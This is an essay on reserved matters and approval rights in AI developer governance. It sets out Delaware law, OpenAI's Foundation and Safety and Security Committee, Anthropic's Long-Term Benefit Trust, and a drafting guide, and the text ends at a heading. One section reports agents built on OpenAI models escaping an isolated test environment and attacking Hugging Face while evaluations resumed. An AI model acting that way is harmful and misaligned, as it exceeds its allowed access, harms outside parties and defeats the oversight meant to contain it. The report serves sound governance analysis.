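# Reserved Matters in AI Developer Governance: Decisions a Company May Not Take Alone, and How to Draft the List

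## What a reserved matter is

A reserved matter is a decision that a company's board or managers may not take without the approval of a named outside party. This approver may be a foundation, a trust, a class of shareholders or a government. If the company acts without approval, the act is either invalid or a breach of contract, depending on which document contains the rule and how it is worded. The term is most common in English practice, where shareholders' agreements often include a schedule of reserved matters. American lawyers tend to say "consent rights" or, in venture capital, "protective provisions".

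Companies of all kinds use reserved matters, mostly to protect money. They have drawn attention in AI because some developers of the most capable systems promised to serve the public and then sold shares to investors who want a return. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, each give an outside body some power over the company. How much that power adds depends on what the body could have done under ordinary company law alone. Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's General Corporation Law sets the default.

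### What boards and shareholders decide by default

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the business and affairs of every corporation under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this the statute's central mandate. By default, the directors decide by majority vote what the company builds, whom it hires, what it publishes and to whom it licenses its technology. Directors must act with loyalty and care, but courts defer to those who do (the "business judgment rule"), so a shareholder who simply thinks a decision foolish is unlikely to overturn it.

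Shareholders elect the directors, and under section 141(k) the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them, with or without cause. They also vote on a few structural changes. Under the Delaware Code, a merger ordinarily requires them to adopt the merger agreement. Most changes to the certificate need a majority of the voting stock under section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* subchapter, but the board has to propose the change first. Even an owner of 90% of the shares must therefore persuade or replace the directors before amending the certificate. Shareholders also vote on dissolving the company and on selling "all or substantially all" of its assets, under sections 275 and 271 in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter.

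Shareholders vote on only some asset sales. The statute doesn't define "substantially all", so judges developed a test, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) sets out. The assets must be "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation", and the sale must be out of the ordinary and must substantially affect the company's existence and purpose. A company can also move assets into a wholly owned subsidiary, or pledge them as security for a loan, without asking shareholders, unless its certificate requires a vote. An AI developer could therefore stop publishing its research, or give one customer an exclusive licence to one model among several, and in most cases its shareholders would have no vote.

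### An invented example

Suppose a group of researchers founds a lab, Tarn, and promises that hospitals and universities will always have cheap access to its models. The founders set up a charity, the Tarn Foundation, and issue it a single share of a special class. They write into the certificate that Tarn may not sell any model it has trained, or license one exclusively, without the Foundation's prior written approval. A few years later, a cloud company offers $2 billion for the newest of Tarn's four models. The directors like the price, and so do the investors, who by now hold 80% of the ordinary stock.

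Under the default rules the directors could sign that afternoon, probably without a shareholder vote, since three models would remain. Under Tarn's certificate they may negotiate and they may vote in favour, but they cannot complete the sale until the Foundation agrees. If it refuses, the sale is dead, and the investors' 80% makes no difference. The investors might try to delete the clause. Section 242 blocks the direct way of doing so, because an amendment that adversely changes the powers or special rights of a class of shares needs a separate vote of that class, and the Foundation is the only member of its class. (A merger might offer an indirect way, which is one reason why careful drafters cover mergers expressly.)

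The Foundation's power is limited, though. It cannot order Tarn to sell to a better buyer or set the sale price, and it has no say over anything the clause leaves out. If Tarn's board tripled its prices for hospitals, it would clearly break the founders' promise, but the Foundation could do nothing because the founders reserved sales and exclusive licences and forgot about prices. A court would probably not fill the gap. Lawyers writing in Business Law Today warn that drafters must state the special rights of preferred stock clearly because nobody will presume or imply them, and the same caution applies to a foundation's special share.

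### Approval, notice, consultation and appointment

Tarn's founders could have given the Foundation several other rights. Company announcements tend to call any of them "oversight", which hides large differences in what the holder can prevent.

An approval right lets its holder block a decision by doing nothing, because the company cannot proceed until the holder agrees. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of American venture investors, publishes a model certificate for companies to adapt. The NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* notes that stockholders can usually give or refuse consent according to their own financial interests, free of the fiduciary duties (legal duties to the company and its owners) that bind directors. A charity that holds shares with this right must still serve its own purposes, but it need not consider whether its refusal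 is good for Tarn's investors.

A notice right entitles its holder to hear of a decision beforehand. If Tarn only had to tell the Foundation thirty days before a sale, the Foundation could object in public, lobby the directors, or sue if it had some other legal ground, but Tarn could still sell once the thirty days had passed. The value of notice depends on the recipient's other powers. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, for instance, OpenAI's nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the for-profit company. An official who supervises charities can do much more in that time than a foundation with no other rights.

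Consultation requires more than notice. The company must ask for the holder's views and consider them before it acts, though it may then do as it planned. If the company fails to consult, a court could perhaps stop it from acting, but only until it has done so. The company can also be the one consulted. Anthropic's trustees must consult its directors and chief executive when they choose new trustees, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

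An appointment right is the power to choose the directors who take the decisions. Section 141(d) allows a certificate to give one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and section 141(k) then gives that class the power to remove them without cause. If the Tarn Foundation elected three of five directors, it would have influence over every question before the board, including hospital prices, and the founders would not need to foresee those questions. But an appointment right is weaker than a veto on any single decision. The NVCA's drafters point out that a director designated by investors owes fiduciary duties to the company and all its stockholders, and the same would be true of the Foundation's three. They might conclude in good faith that $2 billion is a good price. The Foundation could remove them afterwards, but the contract would already bind Tarn. A right to appoint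 a minority of the board cannot block a decision by itself, though it gives the holder a voice in board discussions and access to the board's papers.

A company's governance can combine these rights. Anthropic's design relies mainly on appointment rights, with some notice rights, while the OpenAI Foundation both appoints the for-profit's board and holds approval rights over a short list of decisions.

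### The documents that hold these rights

Founders can write this kind of right into more than one document, and the choice of document affects how secure the right is. The certificate of incorporation ranks highest. Section 102(b), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, allows the certificate to limit the directors' powers and to require, for any corporate action, the vote of a larger share of the stock or of a particular class.

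Bylaws are a company's internal rules on subjects such as meetings, quorums and officers. They may not conflict with the certificate, and in many companies the certificate lets the board amend them alone. If a restraint on the board appears only in bylaws that the board can amend alone, the board can remove it.

A shareholders' agreement is a contract among shareholders, usually with the company as a party. Since 2024, section 122(18) has expressly allowed a Delaware company to promise its current or prospective stockholders that it will not take specified actions without someone's consent, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains. The NVCA's drafters still see an advantage in using the certificate, because an investor can argue that an act in breach of the certificate is void or voidable, while an act in breach of an agreement may be only a breach of contract.

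In a class vote, only the holders of one class of shares vote. Approval rights in a certificate usually work this way, because a decision that needs the vote of a class needs the consent of whoever holds that class. Stream TV Networks, whose dispute with its creditors reached the Delaware Supreme Court, had a certificate that required a majority of its Class B stockholders to approve any disposal of substantially all of its assets or intellectual property. Tarn's Foundation has the same sort of right as the only holder of its class.

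### Venture capital and privatisation

Most of these arrangements come from venture capital. An investor that buys a fifth of a young company can lose every ordinary vote, so it asks for preferred stock with veto rights. Blasier (2016), in *Why do VCs need protective provisions anyway*, describes these rights, known as protective provisions, as among the best ways for an investor to reduce its risk. While enough preferred shares remain outstanding, the company needs the consent of a majority of their holders, sometimes a supermajority, before it takes certain decisions.

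Startup Company Lawyer's *What are protective provisions* (2007) gives an early list that opens with harmful changes to the certificate, changes in the number of authorised shares, and new classes of stock. The NVCA's model, which Morgan Lewis' *What’s New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) treats as an industry standard, has a longer list in its September 2023 version. That list covers mergers and liquidation, dividends, borrowing above a set sum, part-owned subsidiaries, the exclusive licensing of substantially all of a subsidiary's assets, and the size of the board. Investors add items as they find new risks, and the 2023 version includes an optional item on digital tokens and cryptocurrency, which a 2007 list would not have had.

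The model list reflects investors' concerns and has no item on publishing research, the terms of a public licence, or whom the company serves. The item on amending the certificate has optional wording that limits the veto to changes that harm the preferred stock's own rights. With that wording, a company could probably rewrite its statement of purpose without asking its investors. A lab that copied the list unchanged would protect its investors' money well but do little to protect its public promise.

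Governments have used a similar device. When Britain privatised state companies in the 1980s, ministers kept a single special share in several of them, including Rolls-Royce, so that nobody could remove certain limits, such as caps on foreign ownership, without the government's consent. These became known as golden shares, a term for shares, often just one, whose approval rights are far out of proportion to their economic value. The government had a public interest to protect and almost no money at stake, which is closer to the position of a foundation that oversees an AI developer.

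### Why AI developers adopted the device

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organisation began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help scale its research. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a company that could raise capital conventionally, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the equity. A 26% holder with ordinary shares can be outvoted on any decision that needs a simple majority, so the Foundation's control had to rest on special rights.

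Anthropic's founders took investors' money from early on and worried about the same conflict. Morley and colleagues, who designed the company's trust as its outside counsel and so give its side, report that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, saw few laws constraining its developers, and thought only a commercially successful lab could lead on safety. The founders wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to its purpose and still let investors profit.

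Both companies also became public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate. The board does this balancing itself. When a decision calls for it, section 365 treats informed and disinterested directors as having met their duties unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Directors owe no duty to the public because of the public benefit. Under section 367, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. PBC status permits a board to put the mission ahead of profit and requires it to weigh the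 two, but it gives no outsider the power to block a decision. A list of reserved matters can give an outsider that power over the decisions it covers.

The decisions that could undo a developer's promise fall into three groups. The first concerns openness and licences. A developer that has published its models can keep the next one to itself or release it on more restrictive terms, and by default only the board votes on it. The second concerns the mission, which a company can weaken by amending its certificate or by interpreting the existing wording more and more loosely. The third is transactions: sales, mergers, exclusive licences and new subsidiaries, through which the technology may pass to an owner who never made the promise. Shareholders vote on the largest transactions, but they have a financial interest in the outcome because they receive the sale price.

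## The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's list of reserved matters came out of a negotiation with two state attorneys general. In 2024 the company planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business, and that October Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, opened a review. In Delaware the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed the plan after prompting from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, and proposed a PBC under the nonprofit's control. Both allowed this version to go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments. The most detailed public text of these commitments is the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI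 on 27 October 2025, parts of which reproduce the wording of the company's certificate.

### The Foundation's Class N stock

The Foundation's powers depend on its holding Class N common stock, a special class of shares. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, while the Foundation holds those shares it has the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors, and it can also remove them. The word "sole" applies only to appointing directors, so someone else may share the power to remove them. The approval rights in paragraph 7 also last as long as the Foundation holds the shares.

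Paragraph 2 also lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever", to give up the stock. The Foundation would need nobody's permission to do so, and would immediately lose its appointment and approval rights. Its directors owe duties to the mission and to the public under paragraph 5, and they would have trouble explaining why they had surrendered control for little in return. Delaware's Attorney General could presumably challenge them on that ground. The memorandum's notice procedure is of limited help, because it covers a change of control and amendments that reduce Class N's rights but does not mention a surrender of the stock by name.

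### The six decisions

Paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's prior written approval before the company may:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, the document in which a board usually sets out its own working rules, such as its committees and the independence of its members;
2. amend Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission;
3. sign or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (a venture capital term for a merger or sale that investors treat as though the company had wound up), or a sale of material assets of the company and its subsidiaries, taken as a whole;
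4. issue more Class N shares;
5. create or issue any other shares that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock;
6. change the certificate or the bylaws, by merger or otherwise, so far as the change would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the rights of the Class N holder as such.

Half of this list protects the Foundation's own position. If the board could sell an investor nine new Class N shares for each one the Foundation held, the investor would outvote the Foundation within the class and choose the directors. The ban on new Class N shares prevents this, and the ban on other voting shares prevents the same result through a different class. The exception for Class B is hard to interpret, since stock with no vote for directors should not need one. The drafters may have added it out of caution, so that the company could pay for acquisitions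 in shares without asking the Foundation each time.

The protection against changes to the certificate and bylaws applies only if a change hurts the Class N holder, and hurts that holder more than others. If the board rewrote the bylaws so that every class had to wait ninety days before acting by written consent, the Foundation could no longer replace directors quickly, but the company could argue that the rule affected every class equally. The separate class vote under section 242 would not apply to this change, because the statute covers only the certificate.

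The item on transactions applies both when the company signs an agreement and when it completes the transaction, and a single approval covers both. Approval before signing matters because the company might owe the buyer damages if it signed and the Foundation then refused.

Delaware's public summary of its commitments covers the Foundation's power to appoint directors, the mission and the SSC, but leaves out the six approvals. The Delaware agreement itself seems to contain them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign report by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, matches all six to paragraph 5 of Jennings's Statement of No Objection. The campaign regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public and has reason to look for violations, but by September 2026 it had found no public sign that the company had taken any of the six actions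 without approval.

### What the list omits and leaves vague

The list does not cover publishing research, releasing model weights, or the terms on which OpenAI licenses its technology. Paragraph 7 would not require the company to ask the Foundation before keeping every future model closed, or before giving one customer an exclusive licence to a model, unless the licence counted as a sale of material assets or a Deemed Liquidation Event. The NVCA's standard definition of that event includes an exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets, but a licence of a single model would normally cover much less.

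The list also omits OpenAI's safety policies and the OpenAI Charter. Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the Charter, whose principles it is supposed to follow in carrying out the mission. The Charter includes an unusual promise that OpenAI will stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The board could drop this promise without the Foundation's approval under paragraph 7. The Foundation might object that paragraph 4 refers to the Charter as it stood in October 2025, but that objection would be much weaker than a right of approval because the company could act first.

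The memorandum sets no figure for "material assets", though it refers to other documents that may. "Material" is a lower standard than "substantially all", which triggers a shareholder vote by default, but the qualifier "taken as a whole" implies a comparison with the entire group. Not For Private Gain puts the value of the Foundation's minority stake at close to $200 billion, so a $5 billion sale would involve less than 1% of the company. The company could call such a sale immaterial even if the asset were a research team or safety tool that was very important to the mission.

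A public share offering isn't on the list either, although some of the steps towards one might be, such as creating new voting stock. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive, and has asked the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives in the process. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The parties could modify it between themselves, and the public is not a party, even though the agreement exists for its benefit.

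### The Safety and Security Committee's separate right

Under paragraphs 8 to 11, the SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, can stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. The six approvals would not prevent such a release.

On safety and security issues, paragraph 8 of OpenAI's certificate suspends the usual PBC balancing and requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else. This gives no outsider a veto, but a director who approved a hasty release could not justify it by pointing to the revenue.

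The veto is in paragraph 9, which requires a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Paragraph 11 also lets the SSC require specific safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Approvers do not normally have this power. The Tarn Foundation in the earlier example could refuse a sale but could not tell Tarn what to do instead.

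Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair, currently Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information that its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they receive about safety and security. This access is valuable because an approver who learns of a decision only from the company's application depends on the company's description of it.

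The SSC's right differs in legal form from the six approvals because it rests on a contract. The memorandum does not make it conditional on Class N stock, so it might continue after the Foundation had given up its shares, if the contract allows that. But the company and the Foundation can amend the contract. Any material amendment must go promptly to the California Attorney General, who must also receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Neither requirement gives the Attorney General a veto.

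The scope of the right is unclear. Paragraph 9 takes its description of the SSC's work from a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, which refers to safety and security "processes and practices" in the development and deployment of models. That plainly covers the release of a new model, but it is much harder to tell whether the committee must approve a military contract, a cut in the safety teams' share of computing power, or the restart of an internal test after something has gone wrong. OpenAI has not published its contract with the Pentagon or explained how it interprets "processes and practices". Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed that contract, and argues that OpenAI could clear up the uncertainty by disclosing the relevant wording.

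### How the SSC has used its power

The best evidence comes from the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026. Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions or data requests before final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. As Not For Private Gain points out, he gave no details that would show when or why the committee acted, and no independent account has supplied them. Still, the testimony indicates that the company submits models for review before release and that the committee doesn't approve them automatically. Since the company has gone along with every request, nobody knows what would happen if it refused.

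OpenAI's arrangements faced a harder test in July 2026, when agents built on its models escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the decisions that preceded the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until about a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made the attack public.

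It is not public whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes or had any part in the decision to resume. OpenAI says that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The decisions all concerned internal testing, where the scope of the committee's authority is uncertain. If resuming an evaluation is an action "relating to safety and security", the company needed the SSC's approval on 7 July. If the approval right covers only model releases, the company did not need approval, and the committee could have intervened only if someone had told it there was a problem.

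The campaign also lists the company's duty to consider only the mission as "potentially noncompliant", because of this and other incidents. That inference is weaker, because a breach shows that the safeguards failed, but directors who considered only the mission could still have approved inadequate safeguards. Showing that they broke paragraph 8 would require evidence of what they considered.

The committee's capacity is a more solid concern. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. The company is not solely to blame for this, because under paragraph 13 it must provide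 the personnel and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what is needed. If the Foundation wanted ten safety engineers to examine the company's testing, it would have a strong claim to them.

### The overlap between OpenAI's boards

By September 2026 every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. When the company needs the Foundation's approval for a merger, all but one of the directors deciding for the Foundation will have negotiated the merger as directors of the company. As Foundation directors they must act for the mission and the public, and the memorandum requires annual training on how their legal duties differ between the two roles. But directors who have just decided that a deal is good are unlikely to be its most sceptical reviewers.

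The overlap has some advantages. Directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is planning and already read the papers. A wholly separate board would start with less information and depend more on the company's staff. But the overlap deprives the Foundation of an independent second opinion, which is the main reason for requiring an outsider's approval.

Paragraph 14 is a partial remedy. It required at least one Foundation director besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September, OpenAI had not yet named one. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a business that OpenAI presents on its website as a customer. Even with a second separate director, people who serve on both boards would keep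 a comfortable majority on the Foundation's board. The second director could ask difficult questions, record objections and support Kolter, but the two of them could not block a merger by themselves.

### Why Anthropic's Trust appoints directors

Anthropic instead gave its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chiefly the power to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit and public benefit when the consequences of their decisions would reach far beyond the company. An appointment right suits that aim because the directors chosen by the Trust also make decisions that nobody thought to list.

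The Trust has five seats, for trustees with no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round, it amended its certificate to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The Trust's power to elect directors grew in stages towards a majority of the board. The Trust has also had a right to be notified of some major actions, and trustees who hear of a plan in time can replace the directors who support it.

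The process is still slow and indirect. Suppose the trustees learned that the company was about to sign an exclusive deal they thought reckless. They could not forbid it, but they could call the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could remove those directors, find qualified replacements willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute, and hope the new majority met before anyone signed. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust also cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly and would have to act through the board.

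### Who can override the Trust

In the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues defend this as a safeguard for stockholders. They describe the Trust as a modest experiment, and it would be risky to give a new institution control of a valuable company with no way to correct it. The required supermajority rises over time because experience should give people more confidence in the arrangement, and because the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful.

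Founders who want a stockholder override like this have to write it into the charter from the start. Otherwise the Trust could use its class vote under section 242 to block an attempt to reduce its powers. The override presumably works because the Trust received its powers subject to it.

Stein-Perlman, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the override might leave the Trust with little real power, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The Trust's power depends largely on the percentage of votes needed for an override and on who holds them. If the threshold were two-thirds and three investors held 70%, those three could end the Trust by themselves. If it were 90% and the founders held 15%, the founders could block an override alone. The post also noted that the company, and groups of stockholders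 who have held enough equity for long enough, may enforce the Trust agreement. This is probably less worrying than it sounds, because a trust set up for a purpose has no individual beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must be able to act if the trustees break its terms.

In June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering, Fortune reported on a paper that compared the two companies. According to the paper, Anthropic's model is better but has not solved the underlying conflict between mission and investors, and the key difference from OpenAI is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the arrangement. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's investors have no such power over the Foundation's Class N rights.

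### Anthropic's share classes since its listing

Anthropic then rearranged its voting rights to prepare for going public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share, so the new classes should now be in place.

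- Class A is the stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders. It has no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, the Founder LLC. It has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no economic rights.
- Class N gives its holders the same financial claim on the company as Class A, but they can vote only when the law insists on it. They are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and the class has nothing to do with OpenAI's Class N.
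- Class T is the Trust's single share, which elects and removes a majority of the board and otherwise has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

The Class F share's votes rise and fall with the number of Class A shares. If there are *n* Class A votes, the Class F share has 0.501 ÷ 0.499 × *n*, or about 1.004*n*, so issuing new shares cannot dilute the founders' control. Each founder has one vote inside the Founder LLC, and the majority normally decides how the LLC votes. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A stock.

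The founders can also use these votes to elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the board had seven seats in September, one of them vacant. The Trust's majority on a seven-member board is at least four directors, so the founders can elect no more than three.

Class F ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for ninety days, though Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a secondary account of the final prospectus, describes a further 450-day transition before the company takes the share back without payment. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters article in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Class T has no expiry date. If it ended, or passed to someone who did not share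 the mission, directors would still have to follow the certificate's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from reading the filing that the founders and employees can do so together. This fits what else is public about Class E. The filing limits employees' votes to a few matters, and press reports in September described those votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the override now depends on people inside the company, and outside investors have lost some or all of the power they had under the original design.

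Founders and employees can override the Trust, which could be good or bad for the mission. The founders wrote Anthropic's purpose and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they are less likely than a pension fund to abolish the Trust for short-term earnings. But the founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, and many employees own stock as well. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake. The override protects the Trust from investors, but not from managers who become convinced the company must move faster.

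Mowshowitz also doubts that the Trust would use its power as safety advocates hope. He expects it to run the company once enough founders have left, and considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In October 2026 its four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. People with their experience might well be better than AI specialists at selecting directors and resisting pressure. But because the trustees' main power is choosing directors, their own views of AI risk affect the decisions that follow, and there is no list of reserved matters to compensate if they choose badly.

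### The same decisions at each company

The practical difference between the two arrangements shows most clearly when one follows particular decisions through them.

OpenAI's board would need the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in the company's certificate. At Anthropic, the board, where the Trust's appointees are in the majority, would have to propose such a change before stockholders could vote on it. The founders have 50.1% of the stockholder votes, which is enough to pass or defeat the proposal under Delaware's default rules. This would give them a practical veto that Anthropic's arrangements before the listing did not guarantee. The trustees would have no general vote of their own and would rely on the directors they had chosen.

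A merger would follow much the same route at Anthropic. At OpenAI, it would count as a Deemed Liquidation Event and so require the Foundation's approval, and the overlapping directors would cast most of the votes.

OpenAI's arrangement is strongest on paper when a model might be dangerous, because the SSC can halt its release outright. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But it is a committee of the company's board, and the Trust would have to act through its directors.

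Neither Anthropic's Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation has an express right in the public documents to approve a decision to withdraw public access to a model or license it on harsher terms. The Trust would probably have more influence, since it can choose directors who care about access. The Foundation can do that too, and it appoints the whole board, but most of the directors it appoints are also its own directors.

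| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five seats (four filled in October 2026) |
| Source of its power | Class N stock, plus a contract for the SSC | One Class T share |
| Financial stake | 26% of the equity in October 2025 | None |
| Directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| Decisions it must approve | Six listed decisions; the SSC also approves actions relating to safety and security | None in general stockholder votes; section 242 protects Class T's own rights, subject to the override |
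| Power over model releases | The SSC can halt a release | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| Who can end its powers | The Foundation's own board, by giving up the stock | A stockholder supermajority in the original design; founders and employees together since the listing, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Separation from the company's board | All but one Foundation director sat on both boards in September 2026 | Trustees form a separate body |
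| Main uncertainty | The meaning of "material assets" and "safety and security" | The exact conditions for overriding the Trust |

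## Choosing the decisions and the approver

OpenAI's six approvals do not cover licences or model weights, and Anthropic's Trust works mainly by choosing directors. Founders who start from scratch have to decide which decisions to reserve and who will approve them. These choices affect each other, because a list that a government department could handle would overwhelm five part-time trustees.

### Four tests for a reserved matter

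A decision is a good candidate for the list if it is hard to reverse, bears on the company's public purpose, comes up rarely, and is visible to outsiders when it happens.

Reversibility matters because a veto is most useful when later remedies would come too late. If a board picks a poor chief executive, the outside body can press for a replacement the next year, but once the board publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies. The public-purpose test keeps the approver out of matters that the board is better placed to judge. A twenty-year office lease is hard to escape, but it should not need approval from a foundation whose purpose is to protect hospitals' access to AI.

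A company can plan around needing consent twice a year, but if it needs consent every week, the approver is in effect a second board. Visibility matters because the company normally decides whether a matter needs approval, so if nobody outside can detect a breach, the rule depends on the company's honesty. An amended certificate is a public filing and new licence terms usually appear on a website, but a slow loss of interest in safety leaves no comparable trace. Drafters can sometimes replace an invisible event with a visible one, for instance by requiring approval to release any model without a completed safety report.

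These tests show where a veto would be useful, but not whether a refusal would be tolerable, since keeping things as they are can also do harm. The table below therefore sets out both kinds of mistake for ten candidate decisions.

| Decision | Tests it fails | If the company acts alone | If the approver refuses | Reserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | None, for the most capable models | Dangerous copies spread, and nobody can recall them | Researchers and small firms stay dependent on the company | Yes, above a stated level of capability |
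| Withdrawing open access | Reversibility, in part | Users who built on the model lose it at short notice | The company must keep funding a service, perhaps one that criminals misuse | Yes, with an exception for security |
| Changing a licence | Rarity | New terms shut out competitors or universities | The company cannot fix a mistake or close a loophole | Only changes that narrow users' rights |
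| Amending the mission | None | The standard for judging every other decision moves | Outdated wording stays in force | Yes |
| Weakening a safety policy | Rarity, and often visibility | Safeguards disappear when competition is fiercest | Staff keep running obsolete tests | Only named commitments; notice for the rest |
| Selling the company | None | The technology passes to an owner who never made the promise | A company short of money may fail | Yes |
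| Granting an exclusive licence | Visibility, since contracts are often confidential | One customer controls what the public expected to share | The company loses a source of capital | Yes, above a threshold, with a duty to report |
| Moving the company abroad | None | A foreign court decides whether the approver's rights survive | The company stays under a government that may be hostile | Yes |
| Signing a military contract | Rarity and visibility | The model serves uses that the founders ruled out | A less careful supplier may take the work | The policy on military use, not each contract |
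| Stopping a dangerous model | Reversibility | Customers lose a service, perhaps over a false alarm | The harm continues | No; reserve the restart |

The last row shows why the direction of a veto matters. If a company needed permission to switch off a model, the approver's silence would keep the danger running. Reserving the restart means that delay leaves the model off, which is usually the cheaper mistake. (Emergency stops need a procedure of their own.)

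A lab that promised openness will want to reserve the decision to stop publishing model weights, while a lab worried about misuse will want to reserve the decision to publish them. If a lab reserved both, it could not lawfully publish or withhold a new model's weights until the approver answered. The founders therefore have to decide, for each kind of model, whether they are more worried about wrongly publishing the weights or wrongly withholding them.

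### Why long lists fail

A longer list leaves fewer gaps, such as the hospital prices that Tarn's founders forgot, but each extra item uses the approver's time. Suppose each trustee gives the role two days a month, or 24 days a year. A trustee can then spend eight days on each request if there are three a year, but less than half a day if there are sixty. With so little time, the trustees will mostly sign what the company's lawyers put in front of them, and they are likely to do the same with the one request they should refuse.

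Long lists also slow the company down. If a routine licence change needs an approval that takes three weeks, managers will either stop improving licences or interpret the clause so that they don't have to ask.

A veto over routine business also lets its holder demand unrelated concessions in return for consent. Suppose a cloud company invests in Tarn and can block changes to any licence. If Tarn needs a licence change by Friday, the investor can withhold consent until Tarn agrees to rent more of its servers, even if the investor has no interest in the licence itself. Each additional decision that needs approval gives the holder another chance to make such demands. Companies still agree to long lists. The founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company held pre-approval rights so broad that a stockholder sued over them.

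### The golden share in U.S. Steel

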